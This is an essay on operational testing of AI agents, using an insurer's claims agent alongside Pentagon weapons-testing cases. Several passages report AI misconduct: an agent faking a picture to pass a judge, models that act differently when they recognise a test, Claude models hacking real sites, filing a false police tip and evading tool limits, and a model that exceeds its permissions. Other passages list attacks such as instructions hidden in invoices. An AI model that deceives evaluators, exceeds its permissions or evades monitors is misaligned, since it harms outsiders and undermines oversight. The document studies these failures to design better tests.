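An automated judge can rank agents fairly accurately and still pass ones that should fail. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, although people had accepted only 6.3% and 8.3% of their work, respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a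 judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for tracking progress. But with a pass mark of 10%, it would have passed both agents when they should have failed.

Such faults seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, Epoch AI's reviewers graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not find enough information to judge four others.

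When an agent does better on a test than in use, a buyer can often find out whether the test was faulty by having people rescore the same work with a corrected answer key. If the corrected score matches the agent's performance in use, the test was at fault. If the score stays high, the difference comes from the conditions of use. This won't work for models that recognize a test and behave differently in it, because their test answers really are better than their answers in use.

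### When agents do better in use

Human checks can make an agent look better in service than in testing. Suppose the insurer's agent gets 90% of claims right on its own, and a clerk corrects four out of five of its errors. Customers then see 98% of claims settled correctly. If the insurer concluded from this that its test was too harsh and removed the clerk, the figure would drop back to 90%.

An insurer that keeps the clerk is right to count the clerk's help, but it has to test the agent and the clerk together, because the share of errors the clerk catches may change too. A clerk who finds an error in every tenth claim will probably stay more alert than one who finds an error in every hundredth.

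Agents can also improve faster than anyone can study them. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards used in the customer version, so violations were probably less common in customers' use than in the test.

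This is impressive progress on a failure that came from real use, although developers can train a model to avoid failures they already know about. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of trials. If there were 100, the zero-failure rule would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3%.

With change this fast, the insurer can't safely use a correction from someone else's study, such as "expect a third more errors in service", but it can measure its own. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 test claims wrong, and the same adjusters later find 40 errors in a random sample of 1,000 claims it has handled for real customers. The error rate has probably risen by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. That range is wide, but it is based on the insurer's own agent and claims.

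## Designing an operational test for an agent

The insurer needs an operational test to learn its agent's error rate before the agent starts paying customers. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, contains the Pentagon test office's instructions for testing systems that use AI, but it doesn't cover the insurer's kind of agent.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled, because the test procedures for it are the most mature. It excludes generative AI, which includes the language models behind agents, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so the insurer's agent falls under both exclusions. The manual says an update will follow once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature, but the Pentagon does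 not seem to have issued one. The manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a fault of the generative models it excludes.

Two guidebooks from 2025 add methods but don't fill the gap, because both are about developmental testing. The Department of Defense's February guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends early tests of how people and the system work together. It also discusses "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on the system about as much as is warranted. The department's September guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) covers adversarial testing, continuous testing, certifying a system for particular tasks, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the running system and intervenes if it leaves safe limits.

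The manual is still useful to the insurer because most of its rules are about the test data, the users and the attackers. The insurer has to make decisions about all three whatever kind of model it buys.

### Claims the supplier has never seen

Testers should write down the agent's whole job before they choose any claims for the test. The manual calls for a description of what the system and its human users are meant to do together, how they will do it, and what might stop them. The insurer's contract covers each claim from first notice to payment, so a test that starts with an already organized claim file leaves out part of the agent's work.

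The manual then divides the data into four kinds:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Adjusting its settings during development | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can do | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic conditions | No |

The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It must represent real operations, including faulty inputs, and mix familiar kinds of examples with new ones. The testers keep it from the developers and add to it over time.

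The insurer can copy most of this. Claims the supplier used while writing the agent's instructions belong with the validation data, however well the agent does on them. A few hundred claims can serve as the shared set, which helps both sides agree on what counts as correct. The insurer should withhold the rest from the supplier.

An agent makes this harder, because running it usually means sending the claims to the supplier's computers. After using a secret set once, the insurer should assume the supplier could have seen it and move those claims to the shared set. New claims avoid most of the problem, because nobody can have trained a model on a claim filed this morning.

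### Clerks and the configuration

The insurer should pick the clerks for the test at random from the offices that will use the agent, because volunteers would probably like the technology more than their colleagues do. The clerks should get the same training course that everyone else will get later.

The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to check whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, even when it goes beyond its expected limits, and whether users notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. It also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of the operators, but the insurer can learn much of what it needs by planting errors.

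Suppose the clerks review 1,200 of the agent's decisions, 60 of them wrong. They catch 48 of the errors and miss 12, but they also overturn 3% of the 1,140 correct decisions, which adds 34 new errors. After the review, 46 decisions are wrong instead of 60, so the clerks have reduced the number of errors by less than a quarter. A test that counted only the errors they caught would show a reduction of 80%.

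The remedy may be to change the clerks' job instead of the agent. The February guidebook says that testing should inform both a system's design and the plan for how people will use it. The insurer's clerks might do better if they reviewed only the claims with handwritten documents and saw the agent's sources beside its answer.

The test configuration should match the one the insurer will use in service, down to the version of the model. The manual tells testers to consider what happens when a developer compresses a model or converts it to run on different equipment. A supplier could test its full model and then serve customers with a cheaper, compressed one, so the insurer should have the supplier record the exact version used for every claim. The agent should also have the same permissions in the test as in service, because a test in which it can't send payments doesn't show whether it can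 send them correctly.

### Load, faults and an attacker

A test at normal volume can miss a bottleneck among the clerks who take the claims the agent passes on. At 10,000 claims a month, the agent handles nearly 500 each working day and may pass about 50 of them to clerks. If a storm triples the volume, the clerks get about 150 a day. If they can handle only 80, the backlog grows by 70 a day and reaches 700 claims after two weeks. That is almost nine days' work, so the insurer would miss the contract's five-day deadline even if the agent kept up.

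The test therefore needs at least a few days at the volume of the busiest week in recent years. It should also last several weeks, so that slow claims can finish and the agent's saved notes can build up.

Testers should cause faults on purpose, when they would do the most damage. They might cut the connection to the payment system just after the agent sends a payment but before it gets confirmation. A careful agent would check whether the payment had gone through before trying again. Testers could also give the agent a policy file with a missing page, or a database that returns yesterday's records without an error message.

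For the attacker, the manual lists four methods that tests must include. Its definitions are broad, but each has a plausible counterpart in insurance:

| Method | What a fraudster might do to the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | File small, harmless-looking claims so that the agent learns to accept a fake repair shop |
| Evasion | Hide instructions to the agent in an invoice |
| Interrogation | Ask questions until the agent reveals which claims go to a clerk |
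| Extraction | Get another customer's details out of it |

The attackers should have several days and be able to change their approach after each failure, as real fraudsters would. The insurer should report their results separately from the agent's ordinary error rate. If attackers succeed on 12 of 100 attempts, the agent won't necessarily pay 12% of fraudulent claims, because most fraudsters are less skilled and nobody knows how many will try.

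### Three weeks side by side

The insurer also has to compare the agent with its own current practice. The Army's side-by-side trial of the Pentagon's biometrics database, ABIS, is a good model.

DOT&E's *DOD Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS)* describes one of the program's failed upgrades. In August 2013, the new version supported real operations for ten days. Special Operations Command recorded 31 high-priority deficiencies and Central Command 11. Senior users at both commands then asked in writing for formal operational tests before any further upgrade.

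Army testers first tried the new version on recorded data, in February and March 2014. It processed all the data and met its processing specifications. During the side-by-side trial, from August 7 to 28, troops received only the old version's answers, an arrangement called *shadow running*.

Reviewers checked 107 watchlist matches and found 17 discrepancies (16%). These arose because the two versions had loaded their daily watchlists at different times and the lists differed, not because the matching software was at fault. An insurer could easily make the same mistake when comparing an agent with a clerk. If the agent reads a claim file an hour after the clerk does, it may see a document that the clerk never had.

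After fixes, the new version took over for a second phase from October 17 to 22. After about 130,000 submissions over both phases, DOT&E's *Department of Defense (DOD) Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) Version 1.2* (2015) rated it effective but neither suitable nor survivable. An essential function failed every 39 hours on average, and the training did not prepare operators to use the system. Scans before the test had found 102 vulnerabilities of the most serious kind.

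British users reported badly formatted answers during the test, presumably in the second phase, since they had received only the old version's answers until then. Shadow running can show that two answers differ, but not whether the person receiving the new one can use it.

A three-week test on real work also misses anything that doesn't happen during those weeks. Testers could check only 17 of the system's 22 connections to outside organizations because nothing came through the other five during the test. The system ran for 27 days without a complete breakdown, but that gave only 44% confidence that it met its requirement of 1,140 hours between failures. Reaching 95% would have taken about 20 weeks without a breakdown. If the insurer runs its comparison in June, it will have to add claims from ice storms by hand.

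For an insurer, the comparison saves work because adjusters can concentrate on the claims where the clerk and the agent disagree. Suppose they disagree on 240 of 3,000 claims. Adjusters who don't know whose answer is whose find that only the agent was right on 130, only the clerk on 70, and neither on 40. If $b$ is the number that only the agent got right, $c$ the number that only the clerk got right and $n$ the total, the difference between their error rates is

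$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{130-70}{3000} = 2\%.$$

The 95% range is roughly $\pm 1.96\sqrt{b+c}\,/\,n$, so the agent's error rate is between 1.1 and 2.9 percentage points lower than the clerks'.

The adjusters still need to check a sample of the claims where the agent and the clerks gave the same answer, because both may be wrong. If 1% of those 2,760 answers are wrong, the agent's total error rate is 4.6% and the clerks' is 6.6%. The agent would then be more accurate than the clerks but still miss the contract's 98% accuracy requirement, so the insurer should probably reconsider that requirement.

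### When the model thinks it is in a test

Unlike a torpedo, a model may infer that it is being tested from details such as a customer's fictional name or a website with only three pages. If it then behaves differently, the result doesn't show how it would behave in deployment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks a rule on 0.1% of claims when it recognizes a test and on 2% when it doesn't. If it recognizes nine test claims out of ten, the test shows a rate of

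$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\%.$$

An insurer with a limit of 0.5% would pass the agent, which would break the rule about seven times as often in service as in the test. Testing more claims the same way would make the insurer more confident in the test's estimate without bringing it closer to the rate in service.

A model can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic found this when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. All four happened during security tests in which the models were told to capture a piece of data. They were also told that they had no internet access, but because of a mistake, they did. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

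At first, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. By September 2026 it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to judge that the internet was real.

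Anthropic then built a replica of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

The 30% rate in the replica could correspond to very different rates in real use. If a model acts this way only when it believes it is in a simulation, and it makes that mistake in one real case out of 100, the real rate would be about 0.3%. If it convinces itself that it is in a simulation whenever a task requires something harmful, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, the real rate could be close to 30%. Testing in the replica alone can't show which estimate is right. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where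 nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

These figures are from 2026, but the problem affects earlier tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes stress tests in "unusual and extreme scenarios". Such scenarios are useful for finding bad behavior, but they should also be the easiest for a model to recognize as tests. If the insurer instead uses real, ordinary claims, such as one for a dented door, and the tools respond normally, the agent has little basis for telling the test from its usual work.

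That helps less if a model is trying to pass the test. It could behave well whenever it was unsure whether a case was real, and misbehave only when the case was obviously real. Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to avoid oversight, so this concern is more about future models than these ones.

The insurer can check how much recognizing a test affects the agent's behavior by running the same claims in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called John Test, and one that looks real. If the agent breaks rules equally often in both, recognition probably isn't affecting the result much. If the rates differ, the insurer should use the realistic version to decide whether the agent passes. Separating the runs in which the agent mentions a test is a weaker check, because models don't write down everything that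 affects their decisions.

### When a test harms outsiders

A more realistic test is harder for a model to recognize as a test, but it can also put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

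IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in a tip about a homicide through a Philadelphia police form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world effect. It didn't say how many incidents it found or how many runs it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of incidents (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

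Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. That rate, about one in five, is a poor guide to how often the model would take such actions in office work, because its task was to break into a network and its usual security safeguards were off.

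An insurer's test could do similar damage without any hacking. During a test that customers weren't told about, a claims agent that suspects fraud might report a real customer to the police or cancel their policy.

### Shadow runs, replicas and supervised trials

The insurer has three ways to get some realism without that risk.

| Method | Are the claims real? | Do the agent's actions take effect? | Main weakness |
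|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Yes | No | Nobody responds to what the agent does |
| Replica | Some or none | Only inside the replica | The agent may recognize it |
| Supervised trial | Yes | Yes, after approval | Few claims, and a lot of human help |

A shadow run gives the best estimate of accuracy on ordinary claims, but it works better for jobs that need only one answer. ABIS gave one answer to each submission, so the Army could compare two answers. Paying a repair shop's invoice also takes one decision, but a disputed claim can take several exchanges with the customer. If the agent asks for a photograph and the clerk doesn't, the customer never sends one and the agent has to continue without it, so the rest of the test doesn't show how the agent would have handled the claim.

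A shadow agent can still do harm. In one of Anthropic's four categories, the models did harm by reading data they should have paid for or had permission to see. The insurer should give the shadow agent copies of the documents it needs and block everything else, including the open web.

Outages, storms and attacks should be simulated in a replica, because nobody wants to cut off a real payment system or invite fraudsters to attack it. But the replica has to be sealed, and before each test an engineer should check this by trying to reach the outside world from inside it. Anthropic's four break-ins began with test environments that people believed were sealed, and the company scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access to see whether there had been more.

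A monitor is a sensible second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. The insurer's monitor should therefore assess the agent's next action, regardless of the reason the agent gives.

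In a supervised trial, the agent handles a small number of real claims, and an adjuster approves each payment and letter before it goes out. Customers should know about the trial and be able to ask for a clerk instead. With 200 claims and a limit of $1,000 on each, the insurer can pay out at most $200,000, even if every payment is wrong and the adjuster catches none. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because the agent might ignore an instruction to stay under it. To measure the agent's accuracy, the insurer should score its original proposals, without the adjuster's corrections.

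The Army's sequence for ABIS would also suit the insurer. The Army began with recorded data, then did three weeks of shadow running and six days of live use. The insurer could start in a replica, where serious faults are cheapest to find, then have the agent shadow its clerks for a month, and finally run the supervised trial.

The three results may disagree, and averaging them would be a mistake. If the agent gets 98% of claims right in the replica and 94% in the shadow run, the shadow figure is the better guide to ordinary claims, provided the agent and the clerks had the same documents. If the agent pays a claim twice after an outage in the replica, that failure still matters even if the shadow run was clean, because the payment system may not have failed that month.

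## Fixes, updates and staged fielding

The insurer's tests will probably find faults. Once the supplier has fixed them, the insurer will have an agent that nobody has tested, and the same will be true after every later update. Weapons programs can spend years testing, fixing and retesting a system, and their engineers have a standard model of how reliability improves during that process.

### How reliability grows

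The model gives the number of failures that testers should expect to have seen after $t$ hours of testing and fixing:

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ scales the number of failures, and $\beta$ shows whether the fixes are working. If $\beta$ is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If it is below 1, they slow down, which engineers call reliability growth, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. The failure rate at a given moment is the slope of the curve, $\lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$.

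The same formula can count claims instead of hours. Suppose the supplier fixes the insurer's agent as errors appear, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Claims tested | Errors so far | Error rate over the whole test | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 625 | 25 | 4% | 2% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 1% |

On this curve, the agent's error rate falls to the contract's 2% limit after 625 claims, although its average over all those claims is still 4%. Halving the error rate again, to 1%, takes four times as many claims. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* explains that progress slows because frequent faults show up early, while rarer ones take longer to find and remove.

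The supplier might want the insurer to accept the curve's 2% figure without another test. But the curve is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the agent would need nearly 5,000 claims to get down to 2%.

A forecast can be wrong even when a system follows the model perfectly. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page from the US standards agency's engineering handbook, lists 13 failure times that a computer generated from the model. Someone who fitted the curve just before the tenth failure, at about 11,870 hours, would have predicted less than one more failure in the next 3,200 hours, but four occurred. That is the worst point in the data to forecast from, though a program manager could not have known that at the time.

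Real systems don't follow the model exactly. Some fixes introduce new defects, as happened with the Pentagon's key management system. Conditions also change. Engineers might fix every fault they find in cold weather and then see reliability drop in the heat. In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council panel accepted the models for planning how much testing a program needs, but did not support using them to predict reliability without thorough validation. The panel expected such validation to show that the models fail to predict reliability beyond the very near future.

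The study's example of a planning curve includes a margin above the requirement, which is 65 hours between mission failures. The program aims for 90 hours by the end of developmental testing and expects a drop of a tenth, to 81 hours, in the operational test. The operational test still has to confirm the result.

### The AIM-9X missile

The AIM-9X is a short-range, heat-seeking missile for fighter aircraft. The operational test of its Block II version began in April 2012 and seemed to go well at first, with five lethal intercepts in seven shots, according to an early Navy count reported by FlightGlobal. By July 2013 the count was seven in 12, according to DOT&E, and the Navy executive in charge withdrew the missile from the test. DOT&E's briefing on the value of operational testing gives seven successes in 16 missions, so it apparently counts some attempts differently.

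Investigators found that the two main causes were an unreliable inertial measurement unit, which senses the missile's motion, and a software fault. Reliability was also improving more slowly than planned. DOT&E reports that the missile had averaged 232 hours between critical failures when the test began, and that the program projected 316 by the end. The average had reached 289 hours when the test stopped.

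Raytheon, the manufacturer, improved how it made the unit and updated the software. The Navy and Air Force fired five of the new missiles in the spring of 2014, all successfully, and resumed the formal test in June. By March 2015, 15 of 19 scored shots had achieved a lethal intercept. DOT&E rated the missile effective, and the Navy approved full production that August.

The services had to repeat most of the test because every shot depends on the two things repaired, the measurement unit and the guidance software. The original plan had 17 live shots and 44 captive-carry missions, in which the missile stays attached to the aircraft. The new plan had 16 and 28. The spring shots counted toward the new total, which saved some of the cost.

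The improvement from seven in 12 to 15 in 19 is weak evidence that the redesign worked, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the redesign had made no difference. With a starting record of seven in 16, it would be one time in 28. Stronger evidence is that investigators knew what had gone wrong and testers then confirmed both repairs. By late 2014 the new missiles had also run for more than 950 hours without a failure. At the old failure rate, the chance of that would have been only 4%.

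The missile was judged suitable on the F-15 and F-16 but not on the F/A-18, where errors in the aircraft's software made the missile's self-checks fail 80 times. An insurer that connects a proven agent to a different payment system could see similar unexpected failures.

### The AARGM missile

The AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) homes in on the radars of enemy air defenses. The Navy began its operational test in June 2010 and stopped in September after six mission failures, according to DOT&E's *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*. DOT&E judged that developmental testing should have found four of the failures. The program spent most of the next year on fixes, and after the second test the missile was rated suitable but not effective.

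The Navy then planned a software-only upgrade, Block 1, to correct the deficiencies and add capabilities it had postponed. It combined developmental and operational testing in one long phase that began in 2014, without first setting aside time to find and fix faults. Five software versions arrived during the test, so the results came from several configurations.

DOT&E reports that reliability was considerably worse than in the original test. The whole system averaged 20.8 hours between mission failures, against a requirement of 28, and the missile averaged 31 hours, against a requirement of 72. Two of eight live shots landed far from their targets. The software may not explain all of these problems, because four of the nine missiles delivered for testing had hardware failures, which a software upgrade probably didn't cause.

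In June 2016 DOT&E withdrew its approval of the test plan and asked for at least five more live shots. The program office replied that the missile met all its key performance parameters (KPPs). The testers agreed, but the accuracy problems fell outside the KPPs, and reliability was only a key system attribute. Navy leaders sided with the program office and continued the testing as developmental. They fielded the upgrade in July 2017, although according to DOT&E it still fell short in reliability and accuracy.

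The AIM-9X program stopped, found the causes, settled on a new version and tested that, while the AARGM program kept changing its missile during testing. The AARGM's successor, the AARGM-ER, has had similar trouble. DOT&E found that at least four of the AARGM-ER's first seven weapon tests went ahead with known problems unresolved because the schedule left too little time for fixes. TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year* (2026) reports that only one of three weapon tests succeeded in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E reported that the Navy still planned to have the missile ready for initial use before its formal operational test began.

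### Updates that broke working AI systems

AI developers have released updates that passed their tests but made their products worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial.

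Behavior can also change while the model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and hardware that ran Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse. One fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported.

In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes to the product around the model. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance.

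Companies publish explanations like these only when something has gone badly wrong, so they are little evidence of how often updates do harm. Refusing updates is risky too. For example, a customer who stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed GPT-6 Astra's improvement at staying within its permissions.

The insurer also can't count on hearing about a bad update quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic had millions of users who could complain, but the insurer's customers would first have to realize that their payments were wrong.

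The supplier will want to rerun only the claims that the agent got wrong. Suppose the old version got 970 of 1,000 test claims right, and the new one corrects 20 of the 30 errors but fails on 12 claims that the old one got right. Retesting only the 30 would show the 20 corrections but miss the 12 new errors, which occur where the clerks had learned to trust the agent. A retest of all 1,000 would catch those errors and show that accuracy had risen only from 97% to 97.8%.

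### Which changes call for a new test

A full test after every change would cost too much, so the Pentagon's test office proposed three levels of testing for business software. In *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems*, Gilmore (2010) told testers to judge, for each capability, how likely a change was to cause trouble and how badly that would disrupt the mission. When in doubt, they should rate the likelihood high.

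Under the guidelines, testers could evaluate minor patches and maintenance upgrades mainly with data from other tests. A modest new capability needed an independent trial with typical users that focused on its specific risks. A significant capability that could seriously disrupt the mission needed a full operational test. Even for a small patch, testers had to confirm that the program had a plan for recovering from failures. The guidelines excluded weapons, and Gilmore doubted that the approach would help much where lives were often at risk. The software he had in mind resembles an AI agent that processes claims, not one that controls machinery.

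The insurer could sort its changes this way:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| A new or compressed model | Full: replica, shadow run and supervised trial |
| Permission to pay larger claims | Full for the larger claims, with a short check of the rest |
| Rewritten instructions, a new tool or a new document scanner | Partial: several hundred whole claims, including old successes, old failures and attacks |
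| A new logo on the letters | None, beyond checking the letters |

The levels are a starting point. A new tool that can send money should get a full test, and so should instructions that the supplier has largely rewritten. Even removing a tool calls for at least a partial test, because the agent may look for a workaround.

A change that users aren't supposed to notice can still be dangerous. According to DOT&E, the Army's Enhanced Combat Helmet failed a test after its manufacturer changed production to make more helmets, because too many bullets penetrated the new ones. The manufacturer had to use a different material for the shell. A supplier that moves an agent to a cheaper, compressed model is making the same kind of change, and the contract should require it to tell the insurer first.

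Small changes also add up, and Gilmore's list of questions includes how much a system has changed since its last full test. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the agent's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. No affordable partial test would detect one such loss, but together they would lower accuracy from 98% to 96%. The insurer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, and repeat the full test once a year even if every change has been small.

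A full test takes months. If the insurer adopted the Pentagon's aim of fielding new AI models within 30 days of release, it would have time only for its shadow run. The insurer can skip some releases if the supplier agrees to keep the old version running. If a security fix can't wait, the insurer can install it and reduce the agent's permissions until the test is done.

### Fielding in stages

Sometimes troops need a system before anyone can test it fully. The test office cleared the Common Missile Warning System, which alerts aircraft crews to approaching missiles, for use against only the threats in one theater of war. Crews there could then use it without anyone claiming that it would work against every missile.

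In another urgent case, the Pentagon tested armored MRAP trucks while it was already sending them to war. DOT&E found 11 of 19 types effective and suitable. Waiting for complete results would have left troops in vehicles with less protection.

A limited approval is useful only if people respect the limit. DOT&E warned that the military was basing future doctrine on the AARGM missile defeating advanced air defenses, which it could not do. An insurer can enforce a limit more easily, because its payment system can reject anything outside it. If an agent is approved only for windshield claims in Ohio, the system can reject every other claim the agent tries to pay.

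After the supervised trial, the insurer could let the agent pay claims of up to $1,000 on its own in one region. Adjusters would then check 400 finished claims chosen at random. If no more than three were wrong, the agent could move on to claims of up to $5,000, and later to other regions. An agent with a 2% error rate would pass this check about 4% of the time, and one with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 86% of the time.

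The number of claims to check has to be fixed before the test starts, because a manager who is free to choose when to stop counting can eventually approve almost any agent. A test that allows no errors in 149 claims stops an agent with a 2% error rate 95% of the time. But if the manager keeps counting and widens the agent's permissions after any 149 correct claims in a row, the same agent would reach that point after about 965 checked claims on average, or two days' work at full volume.

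The insurer also needs a rule for reducing the agent's permissions. Suppose adjusters check 100 random claims a week and reduce permissions if six or more are wrong. An agent with a 1% error rate would have only about a 3% chance of triggering the rule in a year. If its error rate suddenly rose to 10%, it would have a 94% chance of triggering the rule in the first week. But if the rate rose to only 4%, the agent would keep its permissions for nearly five weeks on average. At 10,000 claims a month, it would get more than 400 wrong in that time. A stricter rule would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

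Forbidden actions need a simpler rule. For example, if the agent sends a customer's records to an outsider, the operator stops using it that day, whatever its average performance. The operator also needs a fallback, such as the previous version or enough clerks to handle the claims.

### What monitored use can't teach

Some managers would say that this makes the gate unnecessary. The largest invoice test covered 405 invoices, while the agent can handle 10,000 claims in its first month. Real customers also do things that testers wouldn't think of. On this view, the insurer should release the agent early with limited permissions, watch it closely and learn from the results.

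That argument is strong for mistakes that the insurer can find and reverse. No affordable test would include as many ordinary claims as actual use does, and the MRAP program showed that engineers can keep improving a system in use. But the insurer learns only about the work it gives the agent. The Navy made a similar argument for Harvest HAWK, a kit that lets a tanker aircraft fire missiles in support of ground troops. The kit had been in combat since 2010 without a formal operational test, and the Navy wanted only a limited test of an updated version, on the grounds that combat had already proved the system.

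DOT&E examined the combat data and agreed that the missiles generally performed well. But nearly all the data came from daytime attacks on stationary targets, from a single altitude. It showed very little about moving targets or fighting at night, so the Navy agreed to work on a test to fill those gaps. Similarly, an agent's record of paying 50,000 small claims shows little about how it would handle large ones. Even its record on small claims is only as reliable as the checking. If nobody reviews the claims it refuses, a customer who gives up without complaining will be counted as a success.

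A stopping rule also takes effect only after a failure. If an agent leaks medical records once in 5,000 claims, the insurer would expect two leaks a month. Stopping the agent after the first leak would prevent the rest, but the first customer would still have lost their privacy. When many copies of the agent run at once, several customers could be harmed before anyone noticed.

For harm like that, whoever deploys the agent has to gather the evidence before use or deny the agent the power to cause the harm. Suppose a health insurer wants an agent to decide requests for urgent treatment. Because a wrong refusal could kill a patient, while a wrong approval costs money, the insurer could let the agent approve requests on its own from the first day and have a doctor decide every case the agent would refuse.

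## Who tests, who decides, and what happens after a failed test

At the insurer, the person who decides what to do about a bad test result may already have promised the savings to the board. In weapons buying, the test office reports the result and other officials decide whether to go ahead, which they can do even if the result is bad.

### A report without a veto

The Director of the test office has to approve a major weapon's test plan and submit a report before full production. After submitting it, the Director can argue for a delay but can't order one.

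Even if the test office withdraws its approval of a test plan, that may not stop the military from fielding the weapon. The office withdrew its approval of the plan for the AARGM missile upgrade, and Navy leaders later fielded the upgrade despite its shortfalls.

The Air Force took a similar risk with its Defense Enterprise Accounting and Management System (DEAMS), which it put into live use after the software had performed badly in two test environments. Repairing accounting software while people use it is risky because its mistakes go into the real accounts, so staff have to correct the records as well as the software. An insurer that launched a faulty claims agent would have to fix the agent, correct its records and get money back from customers.

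An unfavorable test report can still lead officials to cancel or delay a program. After such reports, the Navy canceled the Remote Minehunting System, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief held back the reconnaissance version of the Stryker until it was more reliable. In both cases, the officials who made the decision were also responsible for budget and schedule.

A veto for testers would have stopped the AARGM upgrade, but it might also have stopped some of the armored trucks that troops in Iraq needed before testing was complete. Testers know how well a weapon works, but they are less able to judge how urgently troops need it or what else the money could buy. Testers with a veto would also be blamed for bad weapons but rarely for late ones, which would encourage too much caution. I think the Pentagon is right in principle to separate testing from the decision to deploy, but this works only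 if officials read the test report and someone outside the program can question them when they ignore it.

### Does testing cause delay?

Critics have long complained that operational testing slows weapons programs. The test office replies that the delay comes from fixing the faults that tests find.

The AIM-9X missile is a good case for separating delay caused by testing from delay caused by faults. Its operational testing took 35 months from when it first started to the last scored shots. The program spent 11 of those months repairing the missile and checking the repairs, and another nine testing the repaired version, so the faults accounted for at least 20 months. Without a test, the Navy could have had the missile sooner, but the faults would still have been in it.

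The test office's lack of a veto also supports its reply. The office can't block production, so it can't force anyone to spend a year on repairs. When officials delay a weapon after a bad report, they have decided that the faults are worth fixing.

The critics are partly right about cost and delay, though. The Director can hold up a test by refusing to approve the plan, and the services have to wait for test ranges and targets. Most of the disputes GAO examined added little cost or delay, but a few were expensive.

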